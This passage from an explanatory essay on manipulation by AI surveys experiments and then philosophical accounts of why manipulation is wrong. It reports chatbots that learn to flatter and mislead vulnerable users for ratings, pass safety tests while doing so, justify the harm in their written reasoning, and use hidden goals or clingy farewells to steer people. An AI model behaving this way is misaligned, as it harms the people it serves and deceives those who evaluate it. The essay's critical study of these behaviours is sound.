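This is because a chatbot can earn the most approval by treating users differently. Suppose that 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only to honest advice and the other two only to encouragement. Giving everyone honest advice earns 98 thumbs-up and encouraging everyone earns two, but a chatbot that can distinguish the two kinds of user earns all 100. The chatbot the researchers tested had some background on each user, which hinted that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on it. It could still pick them out when the researchers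 removed the hints about gullibility but left other differences.

This is personalisation, the last step of the walking app's loop, applied to the people least able to cope with it. The chatbot also meets one of the previous section's tests of intent, because it gave users opposite advice about the same temptation depending on how they were likely to rate that advice.

The harm was also hard to detect. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot that exploited 2% of its users scored about the same as the original model. These tests use general questions, which seldom resemble the conversations that trigger the harmful behaviour.

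The remedies worked only partly. The researchers first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three quarters of it. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved the test scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This filtering helped in some settings. In booking assistance, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began talking people out of booking instead, which is harder to catch.

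When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. But that reasoning could easily reassure a reviewer who relied on it.

No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues accept that the action advice setting in particular is unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do if some people reward bad behaviour, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues reply that a tiny minority is enough for training to have this effect. That is a good reply, but simulated users are also more consistent than real ones. A real user might reward flattery one day and resent it the next, which would make the pattern harder to learn.

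On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had begun to flatter users. OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had liked it in A/B tests.

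OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Flattery also isn't always manipulation. Still, the episode closely resembles the simulations. OpenAI added people's approval to what it was optimising, approval went up, and the model began telling people things that were bad for them.

### Competing for customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for an audience. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news stories. The model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, gave their thoughts on both and picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning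 versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what each audience member had thought. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

Another language model checked the results for various kinds of bad behaviour. With the second training method, it flagged these shares of messages:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
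| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in a post | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in a post | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but these numbers are much less alarming than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is the Qwen model's rate rising from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The Llama model's rate fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods.

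It isn't clear that the falsehoods persuaded anyone. After training with the first method, the Qwen model misdescribed products more than 1.5 times as often as before, yet its pitches beat the untrained model's in only slightly more than 50% of contests. Some of the errors also look accidental rather than calculated. One sales pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, when the product description didn't mention the material. One post about a bombing raised the number of dead from 78 to 80, a change unlikely to have made it much more gripping. Perhaps the models became less accurate as a side effect of being trained towards livelier writing.

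El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained model. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. So the descriptions that appealed to simulated buyers also appealed to real people, at least slightly. El and Zou didn't test whether misleading descriptions did better than accurate ones with real people.

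The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites several studies with similar results, in which AI products optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. It adds that training on people's approval may reward manipulation, and that attempts to train models to be truthful can backfire by rewarding subtler deception, which is roughly what happened with the booking chatbot.

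Optimising a measure can produce manipulation that nobody asked for. How often this happens in products on sale is much less certain, because the controlled experiments used simulated audiences and the companies hold the data on real audiences.

### More tactics, little more effect

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both propensity and efficacy. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health. Participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

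Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave an opinion again. About a third learned from cards that argued for one side. Another third talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of pushing one answer but had instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. The last third talked to a model that also had instructions to use manipulative tactics.

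The table covers people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model. It shows the approximate share who changed sides.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance and public policy, many more people changed sides after talking to the model than with the cards. Akbulut and colleagues express this as an *odds ratio*. The odds of changing sides are the number of people who did so divided by the number who didn't. In finance, these odds were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards, and about 3.1 times as high with the model that only had a hidden goal.

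People's behaviour changed less than what they said. Participants in the finance experiments could stake a small bonus on their chosen investments. About 52% did so after reading the cards, 60% after talking to the model with a hidden goal and 62% after talking to the manipulative one. In public policy, people could give part of their bonus to a campaign group. Donations rose from 12% to 15% with either model, which could be chance. In health, neither model made a reliable difference to what people did.

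The team measured propensity only in the public policy experiments. A language model read every reply and looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other model. Yet the model told to manipulate changed the minds of 49% of its opponents, compared with 46% for the other, a difference well within the range of chance. The instruction to manipulate clearly helped to change people's minds only in health.

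Some tactics may backfire. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it blamed another group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and causation may partly run the other way. For example, a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

The model still had a hidden goal in the conversations behind the 8.8% figure, so that figure doesn't measure how often it manipulates people by default. The team also ran conversations in which language models played the participants. In these, the model used manipulative tactics in 22.3% of replies when it had a hidden goal, and in 1.9% when it was told only to help the person decide. This suggests that the goal strongly affects how often the model manipulates people, even without an instruction to manipulate.

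In the same comparison, simulated users drew manipulative tactics from the model about two and a half times as often as real people did, although the situation was meant to be the same. If that holds elsewhere, experiments like those of Williams and colleagues and El and Zou may overstate how often models would manipulate real people. The counts are also rough, because the model that looked for tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples and 57% of the time on difficult ones.

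A larger problem is that the measure of efficacy counts every change of mind, including those that good arguments produce. Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. Someone who moves her money to the safe fund after learning that the risky one can lose a quarter of its value has a good reason to do so. The study had no group that talked to a model arguing openly and honestly for its side, so we can't tell how many of the 62% who changed sides in finance were manipulated rather than persuaded.

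The results also varied by place and subject. Most comparisons between India and the other two countries showed clear differences. Indian participants were more likely to commit money or sign up for something in the health and policy experiments, although their opinions strengthened less. The health results may have been weak partly because of the model's safety training, since participants in those experiments found the model repetitive and unhelpful, and partly because the cards were unusually convincing. A company that tests its system on one subject in one country can't assume the results will hold for other subjects or countries.

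### A hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had already found that extra tactics add little. They asked 233 people to help an imaginary person decide something, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good answer and three that were bad in different ways. A bad fitness tracker might cost more than the person's budget or need an expensive subscription.

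Participants rated the answers, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One chatbot tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of promoting one of the bad answers. Its instructions gave 100 points for succeeding, 50 for steering people to another bad answer, and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

People moved towards a bad answer in about 60% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones with the two manipulative chatbots. With the helpful chatbot, they did so in 13% of the emotional cases. For the financial cases, the paper gives 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract. The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often this happened.

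Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough for a chatbot to manipulate people, even without a list of tactics. That goes a little too far, because the chatbot without the list was still told to think about the person's vulnerabilities before replying, which encouraged it to look for tactics of its own.

This experiment comes closer than Google DeepMind's to isolating manipulation, because the researchers knew which answers were bad and the chatbots were trying to hide that. People mostly didn't notice, and at least three quarters of those who talked to a manipulative chatbot described it as helpful. In the financial cases, 13% of people whose chatbot lacked the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose chatbot had it. So the list made the manipulation easier to detect without making it much more effective.

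However, nobody in the study was spending their own money or risking their own friendship. The products had no brand names, and changing a rating from 7 to 4 had no consequences. People might have checked the chatbot's claims if a real purchase had depended on them. But higher stakes don't always protect people. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system tried to make 108 people commit errors in a half-hour task. The error rate rose by 40 percentage points even though the researchers offered financial incentives of $30.

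### Persuasion by volume

Listed tactics add so little that something else must be moving people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults that looked for it. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of many language models that tried to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Across the conditions, the models shifted ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

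A month later, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring an AI's arguments to each individual, which many people worry about, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. They tried several methods, using people's age, politics and explanations of their own views. Larger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. What developers do to a model after its basic training seems to matter more than its size.

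Supplying information was the most successful strategy. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to people's moral values moved them less than either. Across the eight strategies in the study, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Offering people facts is rational persuasion, but the claims became less accurate as they multiplied. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, it made over 25 checkable claims in an average conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%,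 or about seven, would be inaccurate. The average system made between five and six claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

One of the methods closely resembled the walking app's optimisation. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. They had the chatbot write at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In models that had been through only basic conversational training, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for falsehoods, but the measure didn't include truth, much as the step count doesn't include the reason for walking. Klenk would count this as careless influence, and so as manipulation, even when the reply sent is true.

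People seem to have been persuaded by the amount of evidence on offer rather than by the falsehoods. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't reliably more persuasive. The number of false claims also had no effect of its own once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Nobody could have checked all the evidence, which came to 25 claims in nine minutes.

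That makes it hard to classify what happened to them. Someone who changes her mind because of 15 true claims and 10 false ones has been partly persuaded and partly misled, and the rating scale can't show how much of each. If the true claims alone would have changed her mind, the false ones made no difference to her vote, but she still came to believe them.

### Saying goodbye

Companion apps offer a cleaner test, because a user who says goodbye plainly wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond. Most of the apps earn more the longer people stay. In the paper's three datasets, about 11% to 23% of conversations included a farewell, and people who had sent many messages were more likely to say one.

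The researchers first checked six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app and counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that the companion would suffer.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
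|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legal commitment to public benefit, and about 31% with it. These figures measure the apps' propensity to manipulate, not its cause. The companies may have trained or instructed their models to keep people talking, or the models may have been imitating clingy characters from fiction. But Flourish scored zero, so a companion doesn't have to behave like this. Some of the replies counted as manipulation were fairly mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which many friends say without meaning any harm.

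To measure how well the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. Because only this reply differed at first, the difference in behaviour can be attributed to the tactic more clearly than in any of the studies of persuasion.

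| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A plea not to leave because Jessie needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

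Every manipulative farewell tactic kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline finding is that these tactics raise engagement by up to 14 times, but the figure is that high only because people who got a polite goodbye sent hardly any messages. The most effective tactic kept people for about 80 extra seconds. That is a small imposition on one person, though it could add up for someone who says goodbye to an AI companion every night.

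When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, people stayed out of curiosity. Anger explained some of the messages people sent after the other tactics, but enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed in either case. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite. After a chatbot called Jessie described grabbing one person's arm, the person told it that they might be back after eight o'clock.

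The companion's measure counts "Are you threatening me?" as engagement, just as it counts a message from someone enjoying the conversation. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling. A system that optimised messages per day would learn to use these tactics. A system that optimised the number of customers who remained after a year might learn to avoid most of them, but it might still use the promise of one more thing, which annoyed hardly anyone.

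The researchers found no sign that guilt kept participants in the conversation. They had expected this, because guilt usually depends on a relationship and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year may find "I need you" much harder to ignore, but a 15-minute experiment can't measure how much harder.

### Outside the laboratory

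People in experiments are paid for their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot in their own time. Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better there than material written by people. When AI companies investigated propaganda campaigns that used their models, they found few signs that anyone had widely shared the material produced. Getting a message in front of people usually costs more than writing it, and people also hear from other sources.

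These reasons for calm apply mainly to propaganda, which must first reach an audience, whereas feeds, walking apps and companion apps already have one. Tens of millions of people use companion apps, and Bengio and colleagues report that some users have become strongly dependent on chatbots or developed delusions. A few have killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, although investigations into the chatbots' role in those deaths continue.

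Experiments are badly suited to detecting this kind of harm. Researchers can't ethically set out to cause it. "Does a person's consent make it acceptable?" discusses what happens when they experiment on people who haven't agreed. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, but this removed some of the people most likely to be harmed. If a system learns to treat 98% of its users well and exploit the other 2%, a trial on healthy volunteers could find almost nothing wrong with it.

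## What makes manipulation wrong, and is it always wrong?

A chatbot that encourages a gullible user to take drugs harms that person, which is clearly wrong. The walking app is a harder case, because its false hint gets people to exercise and will make some of them healthier. If the company still shouldn't send the hint, the reason can't just be that it damages people's health.

### Harm

Manipulation often hurts its victims, for example by keeping someone in an abusive relationship or getting them to sign an exploitative contract. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a reason to expect harm even from well-meant manipulation. People are likely to know things about their own lives that outsiders don't, so an outsider who overrides their choice may well choose worse. The walking company doesn't know that one user has a bad knee, or that another has promised to spend the evening with her mother.

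But outsiders sometimes do know better. If harm to the victim were the only thing wrong with manipulation, then successfully manipulating people for their own good would not even be *pro tanto* wrong. An act is pro tanto wrong if there is always a reason against it, though stronger reasons can outweigh that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people continue to argue about whether nudges are wrongfully manipulative even after learning that the nudges benefit people.

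Harm makes manipulation worse, but it doesn't seem to be what makes it wrong, since someone might still resent a trick after finding out that it did her good. One could defend the harm view by saying that suspicion of benevolent manipulators is a sensible rule of thumb, because so many of them turn out to be mistaken or lying. But this doesn't explain why she might still resent the trick once she knows it helped her.

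### Autonomy

A more common explanation is that manipulation undermines *autonomy*, people's ability to run their lives by their own judgement. This explains why it can be wrong to trick people into doing something good for them.

The autonomy view has trouble with manipulation that helps people stick to their own decisions. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He is supporting a choice that she made autonomously. Yet an honest way of doing this would have been better, which suggests that his trick was pro tanto wrong. A defender of the view can reply that the trick is pro tanto wrong because it briefly undermines Tonya's autonomy, but that Irving may still use it because it strengthens her autonomy in the long run.

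Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with autonomy. First, she argues that a manipulator doesn't take away the target's choice and usually depends on her making one, as Iago depends on Othello. Second, she denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse to be subject to manipulation. She thinks manipulation and deception pervade human life and are often benign or even valuable. Her best-known example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by behaving manipulatively, and perhaps couldn't cultivate otherwise.

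The first point is weaker than it seems. Suppose a visitor asks the way to the station and someone deliberately sends her to the harbour. She chooses every turn herself but doesn't get where she decided to go. False beliefs leave people free to choose but make it harder for them to achieve what they want, and it is reasonable to call that a loss of autonomy. The second point is harder to answer. A defender can plausibly say that the tricks lovers would happily put up with aren't wrongful manipulation, but then whether manipulation is wrong depends on what people would agree to, and not only on how it affects their decision-making.

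### Operating people

Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it moves the person just as far. This describes the walking app's algorithm almost literally, since its only information about a message is how many people walked after receiving it. Thomas Hill connects the idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that we owe people respect as rational beings and must never treat them merely as means. On this view, we should reason with people rather than operate them like devices.

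However, Kant's ideal of a rational agent is very intellectual. Respecting people can't mean appealing only to their intellect, because then it would be disrespectful for a widow to tell learner drivers how a texting motorist killed her husband. Drivers who feel some dread about texting at the wheel understand the danger better than those who can only quote the accident figures.

Massimo Renzo's version of the Kantian view avoids this problem. He argues that a manipulator takes over someone's ability to reason and turns it against her, so that her thinking serves the manipulator's ends. The widow's story helps drivers respond to a real danger, so it doesn't turn their reasoning against them. One might object that Irving serves Tonya's ends rather than his own. Renzo replies that Irving has adopted her happiness as his goal without treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

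Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, thinks manipulation is essentially treating people as if they were machines, but he denies that it always shows disrespect. Treating someone this way can be harmless. A man who jumps out at his friend to cure her hiccups is operating her like a machine, and she may well thank him. But this case isn't a counterexample to Renzo's view, because the man isn't using his friend's reasoning. A better counterexample would be someone who calms a nervous guest by steering her thoughts away from her worries. He redirects her thinking, but it would be strange to call him disrespectful.

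### Mistakes

Robert Noggle thinks manipulators get people to make mistakes. In his book *Manipulation* (2025), he argues that manipulation is presumptively immoral because making a mistake is bad. The worst cases also damage people's well-being and autonomy.

One attraction of this view is that it makes the seriousness of manipulation depend on the size of the mistake it causes. Tricking someone into buying the wrong brand of soap is a small matter because the mistake is small. The view also covers manipulation that benefits people, because a mistake can happen to turn out well.

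The main worry is that people who discover they have been manipulated often feel violated, and a mistake isn't a violation. If I miss the last train, my mistake is just as bad whether I misread the timetable or a rival lied to me about the time, but I have someone to resent only if the rival lied. Noggle could reply that a broken leg is also just as bad however it happens, and that breaking someone else's leg on purpose is wrong partly because broken legs are bad. That reply is good but incomplete, because we also think people have a right not to have their legs broken, and the badness of mistakes doesn't by itself show that they have a similar right not to be led into error. A chess player who sets a trap, for example, is trying to make her opponent blunder, and the opponent has no complaint.

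### Other rights

Sophie Gibert (2023) uses cases like the chess trap to argue for a more radical view, that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. She argues that when it is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right the person has against interference.

Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, sets out her argument and replies to it. Gibert describes influences that make people reason worse but that seem to her perfectly acceptable:

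- A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first, so that the ties will seem cheap.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he will attempt risky plays and fail.
- A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity.

If none of these is even pro tanto wrong, then worsening someone's reasoning can't be what makes manipulation wrong.

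Parmer replies that people disagree about whether such tactics are acceptable in court, in negotiations and in games, so Gibert can't rely on her intuition that they are. He adds that, even if they are acceptable, conventions can explain why. Basketball's conventions make the contest enjoyable for everyone, and they can exempt taunting from a rule that applies elsewhere. Parmer's reply is convincing for basketball, where both players know the conventions and can taunt each other. It is less convincing for the shop, because the customer probably doesn't know why he saw the suits first and can't do anything similar to the saleswoman.

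Gibert also has to find a right that is violated in every case of wrongful manipulation. In one example, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of which rights people have, so she can add a right whenever she needs one. He also thinks it will be very hard to find a theory that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them.

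This is a fair demand, but a right not to be misled is a fairly ordinary right to claim. Pressure is a bigger problem for Gibert. The man who truthfully warns his girlfriend that he will sulk all week if she goes out doesn't mislead her, and he presumably has a right to be in a bad mood. Gibert could say that he does nothing wrong, but that is hard to believe. Or she could say that his girlfriend has a right not to be put under that sort of emotional pressure, but this is close to saying that his girlfriend has a right not to be manipulated.

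So no single ground covers every case. The Kantian view best explains why we object to manipulation that does no harm, and Gibert's is useful because it makes us ask what the victim could complain of. Patricia Greenspan helps with both questions by suggesting that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which vary. Bluffing is allowed in poker, for example, so a player can't complain about it, but a patient could complain if a doctor bluffed.

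### The bomber

Suppose the police have caught a woman who has hidden a bomb in a city and won't say where. An interrogator falsely tells her that her accomplice has confessed, and she is so angry that she reveals the location. The encyclopedia uses a similar case to distinguish several views about how wrong manipulation is.

On the *absolute* view, manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, so the interrogator should have let the bomb go off. This resembles Kant's notorious position on lying, and few philosophers accept it. On the *pro tanto* view, manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but saving a city outweighs the wrong. On the *presumptive* view, manipulation is wrong unless something in the situation outweighs the wrong or removes it altogether. On the simplest version of this view, the bomb removes the wrong, so the trick isn't wrong at all.

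To see the difference between outweighing a wrong and removing it, suppose the bomber would have given the location just as quickly if the interrogator had asked her honestly.

| View | May he trick her if nothing else works? | Does he have a moral reason to ask honestly if that would work as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No | Yes, and he must |
| Pro tanto | Yes | Yes |
| Presumptive, with the wrong removed | Yes | No |
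| Baron's combination | Yes | Only if the bomb outweighs the wrong without removing it |
| Cohen | Presumably yes | Only if there is something wrong with this particular trick |

Marcia Baron combines the second and third views. She holds that manipulation is not wrong in some situations, and that in the rest it is pro tanto wrong, meaning that other considerations may outweigh the wrong. An actor who plays on the audience's emotions and a footballer who feints are examples of the first kind.

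It isn't obvious whether the bomber's case is like that. Gibert argues that a negotiator who manipulates a hostage taker owes him no apology afterwards, and infers that the negotiator did nothing wrong, even pro tanto. Parmer replies that the police don't owe the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is wrong by default. The hostage taker has *forfeited* his claim through his own conduct, and the bomber has plausibly forfeited hers too.

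We can test this by changing who gets tricked. Suppose the person who knows the location is the bomber's frightened 15-year-old brother, who has done nothing wrong but refuses to betray her. The interrogator may still lie to him if that is the only way to save the city. But it would be natural to apologise to the boy later and explain why the lie was necessary, and callous to lie to him if patience would have worked. The same lives are at stake in both cases, so they can't be the reason that lying to the bomber isn't wrong. Baron's view fits the two cases best because it lets us say that the bomber has no complaint and that the boy has a real one, which the danger outweighs.

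Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and only seems so because the most extreme examples are. He gives two arguments in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*. First, no feature that would make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Second, manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, get over psychological barriers and understand each other when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. He argues that something so indispensable to a good human life can't be bad in itself.

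The first argument works against the claim that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, but a presumption against manipulation only requires that it usually have the bad features. The second argument's conclusion doesn't quite follow. Surgery is indispensable too, but every incision is an injury that a surgeon needs a reason to inflict. Cohen could rightly answer that calming a nervous guest injures nobody, but many people wouldn't call that manipulation. If we use the word as broadly as he does, we still need to know why the nasty cases are wrong.

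The disagreement is therefore partly about words. On the narrower working definition, it makes sense to presume that manipulation is wrong unless something makes it acceptable. Even Cohen accepts that manipulation is often morally bad. The argument is still going on. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics* for September 2026, with four commentaries to follow in March 2027.

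### Steering millions

These theories are all about what one party does to another. Benn and Lazar argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that this focus misses the main problem with systems that collect people's data and use it to shape their behaviour. They distinguish *interactional* criticism, which is about what each encounter does to the individual, from *structural* criticism, which is about the social arrangements that the encounters add up to.

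They agree that manipulation wrongs individuals by undermining their autonomy and treating them as the manipulator's inferiors. But they think it is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when people end up with something much worse than they would otherwise have chosen. Writing in 2021, they found that targeted advertising seldom changed what any given person did, and that the result was usually just a different purchase. They grant that some people have suffered serious manipulation, such as those whose whole view of the world changed because of what recommendation systems showed them, but for most people the individual complaint is small.

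The effect on a group can still be large. Suppose 50,500 people in a town support one candidate and 49,500 support the other. A campaign sends the leader's supporters a message that has a 1% chance of changing each person's mind. About 505 of them switch, and the other candidate wins by 50,005 votes to 49,995. Each voter had only a small chance of being swayed, but the campaign decided the election. Benn and Lazar call this *stochastic manipulation*, meaning manipulation that works by chance on individuals but fairly reliably on groups.

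They argue that even the people who did switch have only a modest complaint. Suppose one manipulator is almost certain to succeed, while another tries the same thing on many people with little chance of success each time. Each of the second manipulator's failed attempts is only slightly less wrong than one that happens to work. If the one that works were as wrong as the near-certain manipulation, each failure would be almost that wrong too, which is implausible. So a successful attempt that was unlikely to work must be less wrong than one that was almost certain to. This argument assumes that success makes little difference to how wrong an attempt is, so someone who thinks success matters a great deal can reject the conclusion.

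Benn and Lazar think the deeper fault is that a few people hold power over whole populations without having to answer for it. This power also damages trust between citizens, even when the influence is weaker than people think. They compare the situation to living among the Cylons of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, robots that look exactly like people and that a central controller can reprogram. Honest political debate is hard with neighbours who might be under someone else's control.

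This gives them a different kind of complaint from the ones above. A person's claim not to be manipulated is enough on its own to give others a duty. But nobody has an individual claim to a particular distribution of power, so people have to decide together which one they want. Benn and Lazar admit that this leaves them without an easy remedy. Making platforms promote accurate information would give platforms still more power, and giving the job to governments could be worse.

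### Power that nobody uses

Political philosophers in the *republican* tradition (unrelated to the American party) go further and argue that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The master could change his mind at any moment, so the slave has to keep him happy. Philip Pettit calls this *domination*. On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices whenever it likes and get away with it.

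Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this definition to social media and online advertising. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that ring advertisements will follow him online and spoil the surprise. He is adjusting his behaviour to a system he can't control, even though no one has interfered with him. Hamilton acknowledges that recent research has eased some of the fears about social media algorithms. He thinks the companies still dominate their users, because they could use their power at any time and users couldn't hold them to account.

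Hamilton argues that people cannot easily opt out of targeted advertising, because avoiding it altogether would mean giving up most of the internet, often including what they need for work. Those who do opt out still have to live under politicians whom everyone else elected. Hamilton accepts the objection that newspapers and television have always had this sort of power, and says that republicans could criticise them too. This is consistent, but it makes domination so common that the charge becomes less informative. How far a particular company can act with impunity matters much more.

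Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram object that an algorithm has no will and so can't dominate anyone. They think replacing officials with algorithms could even reduce domination, because an algorithm has no moods and leaves less to anyone's discretion. But they accept that a bank's lending algorithm could carry out the will of its makers unless customers can challenge its decisions. Hamilton takes this to support his position that the people who dominate users are the executives who can change what a feed promotes, whether or not the software has a will.

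### What the individual view can answer

A defender of the individual view can accept most of this but deny that unaccountable power explains why manipulation is wrong. Suppose a platform with a billion users sent them only true and useful information, but was accountable to nobody. It would still dominate them in Pettit's sense, but it wouldn't be manipulating anyone. Now suppose the walking company had only one customer and lied to her about her friends. It would have hardly any power over society, but it would still wrong her. So unaccountable power and manipulation are separate wrongs, and neither explains the other.

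Scale also matters on the individual view, since ten thousand small wrongs are worse than one even if we leave social structures aside. But Benn and Lazar are right that counting individual wrongs can't capture the harm in the election case. That harm is to the town's ability to govern itself, and it would be much the same however slightly each voter had been wronged.

Benn and Lazar are less convincing when they play down the wrong to individuals, because the facts have changed since 2021. In Google DeepMind's finance experiments, most people who disagreed with the manipulative model's position changed sides. Even if much of this was ordinary persuasion, the chance of success was far higher than 1%. By their own test, a system that is likely to succeed wrongs each person more seriously.

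### Judging the false hint

The different grounds condemn the walking app's false hint to different degrees.

| Ground | Does it condemn the hint? | How severely? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Only where someone ends up worse off | Not at all for a user who gets fitter and forgets about it, but seriously for one who falls out with her friends |
| Autonomy | Yes | Moderately, since she may want to walk more anyway but plans her evening around a falsehood |
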